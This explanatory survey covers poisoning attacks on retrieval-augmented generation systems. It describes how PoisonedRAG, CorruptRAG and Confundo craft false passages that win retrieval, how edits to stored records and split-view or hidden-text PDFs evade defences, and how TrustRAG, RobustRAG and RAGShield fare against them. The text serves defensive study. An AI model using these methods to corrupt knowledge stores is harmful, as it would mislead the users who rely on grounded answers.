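# Context and state poisoning in retrieval-augmented generation: stored content, cached extractions, source metadata and citations

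## How a retrieval system stores and reuses what it reads

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method in which a language model answers a question from documents that a search system fetches for it. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has numerical parameters that are set by training on a very large body of text. These parameters normally stay fixed after training, so they don't contain information about last week's news or a company's internal rules. RAG supplies such material along with the question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the method its name. The system it describes searched 21 million 100-word passages from Wikipedia and passed the best matches to a language model.

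The answer depends largely on the stored text. Lewis and colleagues tested this by asking the same model who held each of 82 world leadership positions that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, first with a 2016 copy of Wikipedia and then with a 2018 copy. The model named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 copy and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 copy. When copy and year did not match, accuracy fell to 12% and 4%. They presented this as an advantage because the memory is "human-writable", so an operator can update it without retraining the model. It also means that anyone who can write to the memory can change the answers. Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the context (the text that the model receives with a question) or the state (whatever the system keeps from one question to the next).

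In an invented example, a company's travel policy, stored as a PDF, sets a meal limit of $60, and an attacker wants the company's assistant to answer $90. When the PDF is uploaded, software converts it to plain text, extracts the passage with the limit, labels it with the policy's title and date, and stores a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning. When an employee asks what she may spend on dinner, the system uses those numbers to find the passage and copies it into the model's input, and the model answers "$60" with a link to the policy. The system reads the PDF only once, at upload, so the attacker can target any of the copies instead of the file itself.

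### From file to answer

The first copy is the extraction, the text that software produces from a file and the model reads in place of the file. A PDF mostly records where characters stand on a page, so the software has to reconstruct the running text, and the result can differ from what a person sees on opening the file (extraction divergence). *AstroRAG* (2026), a question-answering system for astronomy, is a fairly typical case. It reads each PDF page by page, replaces single line breaks with spaces, and cuts the text into passages of at most 300 tokens (words or fragments of words), with neighbouring passages overlapping by 30 tokens. A passage is the unit the system stores, searches and retrieves.

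*AstroRAG* stores each passage with its file name, page number and an identifier. These are source metadata, which is data about a document such as its title, author, date, origin, caption or access label. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives two uses for metadata, filtering the search and producing citations. Often, metadata is also part of the text that the model reads. The experiments in *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) put the title, author and year at the start of every passage before indexing, and the paper expects that an organisation would do the same with its own documents. In such a system, if the author is wrong, the model reads that error as evidence.

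Next, an embedding model converts each passage into an embedding, a list of usually hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents the passage's meaning. The system stores the embeddings in a vector database beside the text and the metadata. All of this happens before anybody asks a question. When a question arrives, the system embeds it too and compares it with the stored passages. *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (Kim et al., 2026) describes the standard design, in which the same model embeds both the passages and the question.

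The usual measure for the comparison is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers drawn as arrows:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator multiplies the lengths of the two arrows, where a length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Arrows in the same direction score 1 and arrows at right angles score 0. Suppose embeddings had only two entries, and a question had the embedding (3, 4), one passage (4, 3) and another (5, 0). All three arrows have length 5. The passage at (4, 3) scores (3×4 + 4×3) / 25 = 0.96, and the passage at (5, 0) scores (3×5 + 4×0) / 25 = 0.60, so the system ranks the passage at (4, 3) higher. The formula doesn't account for who wrote a passage or whether it is true. A sentence and a falsified copy that differs in one figure may well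 score almost the same.

The system then keeps the k passages with the highest scores. Lewis and colleagues trained their models with k set to 5 or 10; a sample program in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) fetches 200 candidates, ranks them again and keeps eight by default. Software combines these passages with the question in one prompt, which is the model's complete input. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) identifies a weakness in this step, which treats all retrieved text alike, whether it comes from the legal department or an open forum. The model writes its answer with a citation for each claim, and the interface shows the sources so that readers can check the claims. Citations draw on the metadata from the first stage, so the label readers see may itself be a stored copy.

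| Copy | Source of the copy | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | The file | Cutting passages |
| Passage with source metadata | The extraction and the file's labels | Embedding, prompt, citation |
| Embedding | The passage | Search |
| Prompt | The question and k passages | Generating the answer |
| Answer with citations | The prompt and the metadata | The reader, and sometimes a cache |

Each stage uses the copies made by earlier stages as they are, because reopening and reprocessing every file for every question would be slow and expensive. In the Amazon Bedrock set-up of *A Hybrid Retrieval and Reranking Framework for Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the service processes the PDFs when the operator synchronises the store, then retrieves evidence from those copies until the next synchronisation. The copies can also outlast the original. *Retrieved But Not Reliable*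 (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes a demonstration in which Microsoft Copilot for Microsoft 365 exposed content from a confidential document that had supposedly been deleted. That was a failure of confidentiality, but a deleted false passage could persist in the same way.

### Three caches

Many systems add caches, which store finished results. The system uses a value called the cache key to look up a stored result and determine whether it can be reused.

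An extraction cache stores the results of file processing so that the operator does not pay for the same work twice. Microsoft's search service offers one that stores the output of every processing step for every document, in a format that Microsoft says people cannot read.

A semantic cache stores earlier answers and reuses them for new questions with similar meanings. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a design in which each entry holds a question, its embedding and its answer. If the cosine similarity between a new question and the stored one reaches a set threshold, the system returns the stored answer without running the model again.

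A KV cache stores keys and values, the intermediate results a model has computed for text it has already processed. *Tessera* (2026) explains that these depend on a token's position and on everything before it, so exact reuse requires prompts that begin identically. But according to *SAFE-KV* (2026), operators increasingly compute a document's keys and values once and reuse them wherever the document appears.

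### Integrity, authenticity and truth

A document has integrity if nobody has changed it since some reference moment. It has authenticity if it comes from the source it names. Whether it is true is a separate matter. A memo with a typing error can be intact and authentic and still wrong, and a correct figure in an anonymous forum post is true although nobody can establish where it came from. Somebody who corrects the memo's error without permission destroys its integrity and makes it true. (Security researchers also use "integrity" for the behaviour of a whole system: Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, call any attack an integrity attack if it makes the system produce, retrieve or act on content of the attacker's choosing.)

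A cryptographic hash helps check the integrity of stored data. It is a function that turns data of any size into a short value of fixed length. Changing one character gives a completely different value, and finding two inputs with the same value should be impractical. If a file's hash today matches the one recorded last year, the file is, for all practical purposes, the same. This check is reliable only if the recorded hash is kept safe, since an attacker who can replace both the file and the recorded hash can make them match. The hash also covers only the data it was computed from, so a PDF's hash cannot be used to verify the text extracted from it.

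This last limit appears in LlamaIndex's *Ingestion Pipeline*, a component that prepares documents for RAG. It can store a hash for each document and skip any document that comes in again with the same identifier and hash. This works well for noticing new versions. But if somebody edits a passage inside the vector database, the source document's hash doesn't change, so by the same rule the next run skips the document and the edited passage stays.

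A semantic cache can use embeddings as keys, which *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) treats as "fuzzy hashes". Similar texts must get similar keys, or the cache would hardly ever find a match, whereas a cryptographic hash has to give similar texts values that are as different as possible.

A digital signature adds authenticity. The signer uses a private key to compute a value from the document's hash, and anyone can check that value with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that somebody who controlled the private key signed exactly this data. Linking the key to a named person or department requires a reliable record of whose key it is. The signature does not show that the content is correct or current. For example, last year's policy still has a valid signature after this year's has replaced it.

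### False statements and planted instructions

A corrupted passage can contain a false statement or an instruction. In prompt injection, the attacker plants an instruction in text the model will read, hoping the model will follow it as if it came from the user or operator. The model repeats a false statement, such as a wrong figure, without being told to, because the operator built the system to answer from retrieved text.

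Defences against injected instructions do not carry over to false content. A filter that searches retrieved text for commands will miss a plausible sentence with a wrong number in it, and a model that perfectly separates data from instructions will still use the number as data. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), whose *PoisonedRAG* attack inserts false passages, write that one drawback of injected instructions for an attacker is that earlier detectors caught them with very high accuracy. Xu and colleagues find that detecting injected instructions, or training the model to behave better, can reduce harm once the content has reached the model, but that neither prevents the poisoning of the store.

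The categories overlap somewhat, because some attacks store a passage that carries a command. Even so, Xu and colleagues' survey indicates that attack research has focused on stored knowledge more than defence research has. Of 64 papers mainly about attacks, 42 study attacks that begin by corrupting stored knowledge before retrieval. Of 56 papers mainly about defences, four study defences that begin at that stage.

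### Who might attack

The attacker with the least privilege is an outside contributor, who can only add material to a source that the system collects. Zou and colleagues give the examples of people who edit Wikipedia, post fake news or run malicious websites. They cite what they call a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. The attacker in *TriShieldRAG* (2026) knows only the question whose answer they want to change, and has permission to write to the collection. Anyone who can edit a shared wiki page meets these conditions.

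An ordinary user of a shared service may be unable to add documents, but if the service has a semantic cache, the user can write to that cache by asking a question. *LaCache* (2026) considers a user who words a question so that the system stores a harmful answer and another person's innocent question later matches the entry.

Someone with write access to a store (the vector database, a cache or the metadata table) can replace existing copies as well as add new ones. The attacker might be an employee, a contractor or an intruder with stolen credentials. The storage software may not prevent this. *TriShieldRAG* points out that a retrieval library such as FAISS, a common tool for searching embeddings, doesn't track who owns a document or who may write, so the surrounding system has to enforce those rules.

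The last case is an insider who is authorized to sign documents. If this person signs a false document, every hash matches and the signature is valid, so only a check on the content or a second person's approval can block it.

Some published threat models divide attackers differently. In *RAG Security and Privacy*, Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025) sort them by whether they can see inside the model and the retriever, and whether they already know some of the training data or the stored documents. An "insider" in that scheme is someone who can see the system's internals. The scheme suits the study of leaks, which are a large part of that paper, but for poisoning, what an attacker can write matters at least as much as what they can see.

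### The early trust in grounding

The early case for RAG rested on grounding, which means tying an answer to documents. Lewis and colleagues argued that a model grounded in "real factual knowledge (in this case Wikipedia)" would invent less. When they asked people to compare 452 pairs of generated texts, the evaluators judged the RAG text more factual in 42.7% of cases and the text from BART, a comparable model without retrieval, in 7.1%. Five years later, *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) repeated the finding that retrieval significantly reduces invented answers, on the condition that the system can find a correct reference.

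A model that invents less is more faithful to its documents, which makes it more accurate if they are right and more reliably wrong if they are not. Some researchers saw part of this problem early. Lewis and colleagues conceded that no external source would ever be entirely factual. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick et al. (2022) trained a model to back its answers with quotations and warned that "not all claims supported by evidence are true". But a source that somebody has falsified with a particular question in mind is a worse problem than one that merely contains errors, and designers often didn't consider it. *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) still described a trustworthy collection as a common assumption.

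## False and altered passages in the stored collection, from 2024

In February 2024, Zou and colleagues published PoisonedRAG, which they called the first knowledge corruption attack on RAG. The attacker chooses a question and a wrong answer, then adds a few texts to the collection so that the system gives that answer. The attacker cannot read the collection or query the model and, in the harder of the two versions, also knows nothing about the search system.

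### Five false passages per question

A false passage must meet two conditions to work. The retrieval condition is that its embedding is close enough to the question's for the search to return it among the top k passages. The generation condition is that the model gives the wrong answer when it reads the passage. These can conflict, because a text that only repeats the question is easy to find but contains no answer, while a convincing false article might share too little of the question's wording to be retrieved. Zou and colleagues therefore joined two pieces of text, one that matches the question and one that states the falsehood. A language model wrote the false statement and rewrote it, up to a set number of times, until a model given only that statement as context gave the wrong answer. This took about two requests to GPT-4 per passage on average.

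The researchers attacked 100 questions from each of three standard datasets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, which draw on Wikipedia, and MS-MARCO, which draws on web pages. The collections held between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts. Without an attack, the system answered 70% to 83% of the questions correctly. With five false texts per question, it gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the Natural Questions, 99% of the HotpotQA questions and 91% of the MS-MARCO questions. Each study defines this attack success rate for itself; here, an answer counted if it contained the attacker's answer word for word. Across eight models, the largest of which were GPT-4 and PaLM 2, the rate ranged from 88% to 99%. The paper's summary gives the rate as 90%.

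On Natural Questions, simpler attacks succeeded 3% of the time with texts that only matched the question and 69% of the time with texts that only stated the falsehood. On HotpotQA, the false statement alone succeeded every time, because it was similar enough to the question for the search to find it. An attacker may not need any special technique beyond writing a clear false article on the right subject.

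Five false texts among millions can have a large effect because the model reads only the passages the system retrieves. The default was five passages, and on Natural Questions 96% of those were false, so the model usually saw five passages that agreed on the wrong answer and none that contradicted them. When Zou and colleagues raised the number of retrieved passages (k) above five, genuine passages came back into the prompt and the success rate fell. The result is therefore better evidence of how easily false passages reach the top of the search results than of whether a model prefers a false passage to a true one.

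The attack also worked on a chatbot the researchers built from 21 million passages of Wikipedia, with success rates of 94% to 100%. It was weaker against an agent, a program in which the model decides what to search for and can search several times. Success rates against the agent were 72%, 58% and 52% on the three datasets.

### One false passage, and realistic processing

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, objected that an attacker can rarely fill the search results. They took 50 questions from Natural Questions, retrieved five passages for each without any attack, and had GPT-4o-mini judge which passages were relevant. Most questions had fewer than three. Five false texts would outnumber these relevant passages, but inserting that many takes the attacker more effort and is easier for the operator to notice. When they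 allowed PoisonedRAG only one text per question, the version that requires no knowledge of the search system had a success rate between 52% and 69% on Natural Questions.

The CorruptRAG attack uses one text, which claims that the passages with the correct answer are out of date. This exploits the tendency of language models to favor recent information. The attacker must know the correct answer, but can easily get it by asking the system beforehand. In a second version, a language model rewrites the text as a coherent piece of false knowledge so that it also affects related questions. The attacks succeeded 84% to 98% of the time on GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo, and about as often when the system retrieved 30 passages instead of five. A single false passage can therefore override many genuine ones if it includes a reason to discount them.

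Both papers tested conditions that favoured the attacker. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, point out that such tests often use very short documents, which the system stores whole. Real documents are longer, and the system cuts them into passages at points that the attacker can't predict. A cut may separate the part of a false text that matches the question from the part that states the falsehood. Users also vary in how they word their questions. When Hu and colleagues reworded the questions, the success rates of four older attacks, already lower in this more realistic set-up, fell by a further 40–50%.

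The Confundo attack uses a small language model trained to write false texts that are easy to retrieve, lead to the wrong answer for several wordings of the question, still work after a random cut, and read fluently. The target system split documents into passages of 128 tokens and gave the answering model the three top-ranked passages. With one false text of about 31 words per question, Confundo succeeded on 88% of questions about the Harry Potter books when Llama3-8B wrote the answers, compared with 54% for the best older attack. Rewording the questions reduced its success rate by only 7%.

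| Attack | False texts per question | Passages the model read | Models | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 5 | 5 | Eight, including PaLM 2, GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 | 88–99% |
| CorruptRAG | 1 | 5 | GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo | 84–98% |
| Confundo | 1 | 3 | Several, including Qwen3-8B, Llama3-8B and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86–92% |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the datasets and set-ups differ. The newest models tested in the three papers, Qwen3-8B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, so current models may do better or worse than the table suggests. A newer model might be better at detecting that one passage contradicts the rest. But if the only passage on a subject is false, there is no contradiction to detect, and a newer model will repeat it just as an older one would.

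### Filtering and clustering

One defense is to remove suspicious passages before the model reads them. Many filters use perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Garbled or unnatural text has high perplexity. Zou and colleagues found that a threshold low enough to catch most of their false passages also discarded a large share of the genuine ones. This is to be expected, because a language model wrote the false statements and language models write predictable prose. Confundo's texts had an average perplexity of about 13, while the genuine Harry Potter collection scored about 23, so a perplexity filter would tend to remove the genuine passages first.

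Other simple measures did little better. Removing exact duplicates left PoisonedRAG's success rates unchanged, because the attack generates each text separately. Rewording the user's question before the search reduced its success rate on Natural Questions from 97% to 87%. Zhang and colleagues also asked a language model to detect poisoned input. The model caught 95% of the attacks that used an explicit instruction but only 10% of those that used CorruptRAG, and wrongly flagged 20% of clean cases. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang et al., 2025) compared thirteen attacks and seven defences, and *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) summarises the outcome as broad susceptibility across different designs.

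Clustering looks for false passages by their similarity to each other instead of judging the quality of each one. An attacker who writes five texts to support the same wrong answer to a question tends to produce texts with similar embeddings. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) describes a filter that groups passages with k-means, which assigns each item to the nearest of a chosen number of centres and moves the centres until the groups stop changing. The filter then drops passages that are too close to the centre of their group. This could also remove genuine passages that are similar, such as the same paragraph in several editions of a manual.

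*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known defence of this kind and works in two stages. It first divides the retrieved passages into two clusters and looks for one that is unusually tight. Before removing that cluster, it measures how many words the passages share. A cluster of several false texts has high overlap. A cluster with one false text and some genuine ones has lower overlap, so the system keeps it to avoid losing the genuine passages.

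In the second stage, the model generates statements about the question from its training alone, without looking at any passage. It compares these with the remaining passages, groups the statements that agree, discards those that conflict or are irrelevant, and answers from whichever source seems more reliable. When only one passage was false, most of the protection came from this second stage, because clustering can't do much against a single text. On HotpotQA with the model Mistral-Nemo-12B, one PoisonedRAG text succeeded 68% of the time against an undefended system, 54% with clustering alone and 13% with both stages. On MS-MARCO the figures were 43%, 44% and 12%.

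This success depends on what the model learned in training. Without any retrieved passages, Mistral-Nemo-12B correctly answered 57% of the HotpotQA questions and 70% of the others, because they concern public facts in its training data. But operators tend to use RAG for material that training doesn't cover, such as the travel policy's $60 meal limit, or for facts that have changed since training, so what the model learned may be out of date. TrustRAG's results on public trivia therefore probably overstate how well it would protect those operators.

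### Separate answers and a vote

RobustRAG (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*) divides the retrieved passages into groups and has the model answer the question from each group separately. It doesn't try to identify the false passage, which can mislead the model only in its own group. Dividing k passages into groups of ω gives k/ω groups, rounded up, so ten passages in groups of two give five answers.

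The system then combines answers that may be worded differently, such as "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest". One method extracts the keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each keyword, and keeps the frequent ones. The model then writes the final answer from those keywords, without the passages. Each keyword counts only once per answer, so repeating a claim within a false passage doesn't raise the count. With one passage per group, f false passages can add at most f to the count of any keyword. A second method combines the model's predictions at each word of the answer. For each group, the model calculates a probability for every possible next word. No probability can exceed 1, so a single group has limited influence on the total.

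Because of these limits, Xiang and colleagues can prove that, for some questions, the answer stays correct whatever an attacker writes in a given number of false passages, even if the attacker knows the whole defence. This guarantee covered 38% of the questions in RealtimeQA, a dataset about recent news. Without an attack, the system answered 71% correctly, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. The defence reduced the success rates of PoisonedRAG and injected instructions from over 90% to about 10%. The tests used Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, and mostly involved small attacks, such as one false passage among ten.

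In a simplified version of such a vote, each passage that answers the question counts as one vote for its answer, and passages without an answer don't count. If g passages contain the true answer and f contain the false one, the true answer wins when g is greater than f.

| True answer (g) | False answer (f) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | The true answer wins |
| 2 | 1 | The true answer wins |
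| 1 | 1 | Tie |
| 0 | 1 | The false answer wins |
| 0 | 5 | The false answer wins |

The bottom row is PoisonedRAG's default case, in which false texts take all five places. The number of passages retrieved is a poor guide to g. Zhou and colleagues cite an estimate by Wang et al. (2024) that about 70% of retrieved documents don't directly contain the true answer, which would leave three genuine votes among ten passages. Those would outnumber one or two false votes, but not three. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that if the useful genuine passages do not outnumber the false ones, even a person who had only those passages could not answer reliably. An attacker who knows about the vote can try to supply the majority. *Cordon-MAS* (2026), which compares its own defence with RobustRAG and TrustRAG, includes attackers who plant documents that corroborate one another.

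Having the model answer from each passage separately should also weaken CorruptRAG, because its text works by discrediting the other passages and can't do that when the model reads each one in isolation. Zhang and colleagues tested neither RobustRAG nor TrustRAG, however, so their paper doesn't show whether this is true. They did find slight support for it with a simpler defense. Adding correct knowledge to the prompt reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 69% to 14%, but CorruptRAG's only from 97% to 80%.

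The vote lowers accuracy even when nobody attacks. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, the keyword version of RobustRAG reduced Mistral-Nemo-12B's accuracy from 78% to 54% on HotpotQA and from 82% to 72% on MS-MARCO. The loss was probably larger on HotpotQA because its questions often require facts from two articles, and a model that reads the articles in separate groups can't combine them. Bigger groups would help but leave fewer votes. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026), a paper on military networks, states that both RobustRAG and TrustRAG need extra calls to the model, which makes them too slow for real-time decisions.

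### Edits to genuine records

All these defences check for additions to the collection. An insider or intruder with write access can instead change an existing record. In the travel example, the attacker replaces 60 with 90 in the stored passage. The edited passage keeps the original's place in the search results, its title and its date, so it already meets the retrieval condition. It doesn't belong to a suspicious cluster, and its prose is as natural as before.

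Editing a genuine passage also distorts a vote more than inserting a false one does. If g genuine passages state the true answer, one insertion leaves g votes against one, unless the false passage pushes a genuine one out of the top k. One edit turns a true vote into a false one, which leaves g − 1 against one. The true answer therefore needs at least three genuine passages to win after an edit, compared with two after an insertion, counting the passages that existed before the attack. If only one existed, the edit leaves the true answer with no votes.

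Patil (2026), in *RAGShield*, measured how much such an edit changes a passage's embedding. Patil took 12 passages in the style of US government documents, made 174 altered versions by changing figures, and compared each with its original in two common embedding models, MiniLM and BGE. The mean cosine similarity was 0.9989 with MiniLM and 0.9979 with BGE, where 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction. Raising a tax deduction from $22,500 to $72,500 gave a similarity of 0.9998. The size of the change made almost no difference. With MiniLM, the average similarity was 0.9989 both for changes of less than 1% and for changes of more than 100%.

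To explain this, Patil offers a proof that applies to "any embedding model" that pools the vectors of a passage's tokens. Suppose a passage has n tokens, its embedding is the average of their n vectors, and the altered number occupies t of them. If no token's vector moves by more than B, the proof concludes that the embedding moves by at most

(t / n) × B

A two-token number in a 100-token passage could then move the embedding by at most 0.02 × B, and a longer passage would lower that limit.

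The step that fails is the assumption that only the number's own t vectors change. It would be correct if every token had a fixed vector, like an entry in a dictionary. MiniLM and BGE are contextual encoders, which calculate each token's vector from the tokens around it. When the number changes, the vectors for "deduction", "single" and every other word can change as well. All n vectors then belong in the sum, and the factor t/n disappears:

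change in embedding ≤ (sum of the changes in all n token vectors) / n ≤ B

Suppose B is 1, the two number tokens each move by 1, and the other 98 tokens each move by 0.1. If all the movements point the same way, the embedding moves by (2 + 9.8) / 100 = 0.118, almost six times the supposed maximum of 0.02. The argument therefore doesn't rule out embedding models that are sensitive to changed figures, including ones trained for that purpose.

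The proof and the measurements also use different scales. The proof limits the distance between two embeddings, whereas the reported "perturbation" is 1 minus their cosine similarity. For vectors of length 1, the distance is √(2 × (1 − cosine)), so a similarity of 0.9979 is a perturbation of 0.0021 but a distance of 0.065. Patil reports no detections at a threshold of 0.05, which is true when the threshold is applied to the perturbation. If it were applied to the distance, as in the proof, an altered passage with BGE's average similarity would exceed it.

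In two widely used models, a false figure in a short official passage hardly changes the embedding, and a large falsehood changes it no more than a small one. Patil repeated the test on 100 pairs from real publications of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, and found a mean similarity of 0.9996. Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because a legitimate annual update changes a figure in the same way as a fraudulent edit, and the embedding alone can't distinguish them. The headline "sensitivity gap" of 1,459, which compares the percentage change in the figure with the change in the embedding, adds little because anyone can increase it by choosing a more extreme false figure.

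It is less certain how often existing defences miss these edits. The abstract of *RAGShield* reports that embedding-based defences missed 79–90% of 430 attacks on IRS documents, but according to the detailed results, that range comes from a separate set of 100 attacks on an artificial collection of 1,012 passages. In that set, a simple similarity threshold missed 79% of the edits, RobustRAG 88%, TrustRAG 89% and RAGPart 90%. Patil ran only the similarity threshold on the 430 IRS attacks, and it missed 81.6% of them.

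Patil also rebuilt the published defences from their descriptions, so the originals might perform differently. RobustRAG compares the model's answers, so it isn't really an embedding-based defence. It fails here because, as Patil notes, the altered passage is often the only one on its subject, so there is no majority to outvote it (see the vote table).

### Comparing figures across sources

The remedy, also called *RAGShield*, ignores embeddings and compares the figures directly. Software first searches each passage for dollar amounts and percentages. It then identifies what each figure refers to, using 120 hand-written patterns for subjects such as "standard deduction" and 16 for qualifiers such as "single filer". If a sentence doesn't name a subject, the software uses the subject of a nearby sentence. It stores each figure in a database with its source, as an entry such as "standard deduction,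 single filer, 15,000, US dollars".

When a document arrives, or when the search returns a passage, the system compares its figure with those other sources give for the same item. If there are at least two other sources, the figure counts as verified when more than 80% of them agree, suspicious when none do, and disputed otherwise. If there is only one, a mismatch makes the figure suspicious, while a match leaves it unverified. Suppose three sources give $15,000 and a new passage gives $15,500. None of the three agree with the new figure, so the system blocks the passage and gives the model a passage with the agreed figure instead. The system also checks the timing of changes against a calendar. US tax amounts, for example, normally change on 1 January after an announcement in the autumn, and the system flags a change at any other time.

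Patil reports an attack success rate of 0% on the 430 IRS attacks. The collection consisted of 2,742 passages from five publications, and the software found 199 distinct figures in it. Patil attacked only the 86 figures that appeared in at least two passages. The other 113 had no second passage to compare with. Patil made five false versions of each of the 86: four higher by $1, $100, $500 and $1,000, and one lower by about 3% to imitate the previous year's value. The 0% therefore applies only to figures that the method can check, and to edits that Patil, who designed the defence, made by formula.

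The patterns are the easiest part to evade. In a test with seven ways of disguising a figure, 43 of 139 attempts got through, all because the software didn't recognise the figure. Writing a number in words, such as "fifteen thousand", was enough, though converting words to digits would fix this. Patil argues that a disguised figure is also harder for the language model to repeat, but reports no measurement of this, and current models read numbers in words without difficulty. The patterns are also specific to US government text, and Patil increased their number from 45 to 120 while testing on the same IRS collection. The final version linked 99.8% of the figures to a subject, but that counts any link, correct or not, which matters when two different allowances appear in neighbouring sentences.

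The paper's test for false alarms is also of little help. Patil ran the system on 100 passages of general text that contained no government figures, so it had nothing to check and raised no alarms. An operator would want to know how often it blocks a genuine passage because the figure is new, the figure applies to a different group, or the patterns misidentified its subject. Patil tested the whole system, including a language model, on only eight questions. The model, TinyLlama, is very small by current standards. It answered none of the eight correctly from the altered passages, and seven with the check in place.

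The check's most basic limit is that it needs independent sources. Patil defines sources as independent if they publish a figure through different channels, such as an IRS notice and the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. But in the IRS test, two sections of the same publication could count as two sources. Someone who can edit that publication may be able to change both, and the check would then find perfect agreement on the false figure. In another test, Patil corrupted the comparison database. Detection was 83.3% both when all three sources were correct and when one was false, but it fell to 45.8% when all three were false.

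Many organisations state a rule in only one place so that versions can't contradict each other. The travel policy's meal limit could be checked against another document only if one, such as the expense form, also gave the limit and the attacker hadn't edited that document too. For a figure with a single source, the system has to compare the stored passage with an earlier or protected copy of the same document.

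## Extracted text that differs from the visible document, 2025 and 2026

A protected copy of the original document is useful for checking a stored passage only if the software extracted the right text from that document. An attacker who prepares the file can cause the software to give the model different text from what a person sees when opening it, even if nobody changes the file afterward.

Extracted text can differ from the visible document because a PDF file handles display and extraction separately. The drawing commands that make up a PDF page store text as character codes, which are numbers with no fixed meaning. To display a code, a viewer finds the matching shape in the font and paints it. To extract the text, other software looks up the code's letter in a separate table. If the table is missing, the software infers the letter from the name of the shape or, failing that, treats the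 code itself as a letter. The PDF standard doesn't require the displayed and extracted text to agree. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, explain that the standard separates the two processes on purpose, so that search, copying and screen readers work with unusual fonts.

In the travel example, the attacker could supply a PDF that shows $60 on the page but yields $90 when its text is extracted. The manager who approves the policy sees $60, and the file's hash and any signature on it remain valid.

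### Hidden text

Research in 2025 mostly concerned text that readers can't see, such as white letters on a white page. In *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text*, Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues (2025) used PhantomText, an automated toolkit with 19 techniques for injecting or disguising content in Word, HTML and PDF files. They tested these techniques on five popular data loaders, the components that extract text for RAG, and succeeded in 74.4% of 357 scenarios. The attacks also worked on complete RAG systems, including Google's NotebookLM and OpenAI Assistants. The 74.4% is an average over combinations the researchers chose, so it doesn't show how often the attacks would succeed against any particular system. It does show that common loaders pass on a lot of text without checking whether a person could see it.

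Web pages can also contain hidden instructions. For *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, Guo and Wei (2026) built 6,200 pages in the style of social media and planted instructions in places such as invisible sections, the image descriptions that screen readers use, and zero-width characters. Without defences, the models followed the planted instruction for 24.9% of the questions on average. Sanitising the pages, which removes invisible elements and risky attributes, lowered this to 13.1% and added a median of 31 milliseconds to a response time of about one second. It had almost no effect on instructions hidden with zero-width characters, which succeeded 23.2% of the time before and 23.0% after. A separate clean-up of the character codes reduced that rate to 7.8%.

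The average fell to 4.7% with both measures and a rule that every sentence of the answer must cite a retrieved passage. Almost half of the remaining failures came from visible instructions, which a filter for hidden text wouldn't remove. Guo and Wei counted only cases where the model obeyed an instruction, so their figures don't measure how often a hidden false statement would reach an answer.

Hidden text is easier to detect in the original file than in extracted text, which no longer shows where the words were or what colour they had. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) tested this in *CrackedPDFs* with 29,322 generated PDFs, a third of which contained a hidden instruction. Meta's PromptGuard classifier, given only the extracted text, detected 25% of the injected files. A detector that combined the text with features of the PDF, such as off-page positions and tiny fonts, missed two of 973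 injected files and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless ones. Half of the harmless files were close counterparts of injected ones, and the reported accuracy on that half implies that it contained nearly all the false alarms. The false alarm rate for those files was therefore about 8%, compared with 4% for all harmless files.

All these PDFs were synthetic and one page long, so the results are hard to generalize. A simple model based on word frequencies scored perfectly on the same test, but only because the generator had left telltale markers in the text. The combined detector also had trouble with some kinds of attack that were absent from its training data. For acrostic instructions, it ranked the injected file above its harmless counterpart in 42% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. *PhantomLint* (2025), another detector of hidden prompts, did better on real documents. Its false alarm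 rate was about 0.092%, or roughly three documents, in a test on 3,402 PDF and HTML documents that included academic papers, theses and CVs.

These methods all rely on the reader not seeing the attacker's text. *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats* (2025) described a partial exception, in which an altered font maps character codes to the wrong shapes. The reader sees letters on the screen, but the model receives different characters.

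### Four ways to split a PDF

Liu and Ming looked for ways to make a PDF with two readings, which they call a split-view PDF. They started with a machine-readable version of the rules for PDF objects, had a language model suggest points where programs might interpret a file differently, and tested 532 groups of variants on several open-source PDF programs. In 72 groups, the programs extracted different text from the same file. Liu and Ming merged the groups with a common cause and kept only those whose visible page was stable, which left 25 "extraction gaps" in four families. They found no close counterpart for 14 of these gaps in earlier research.

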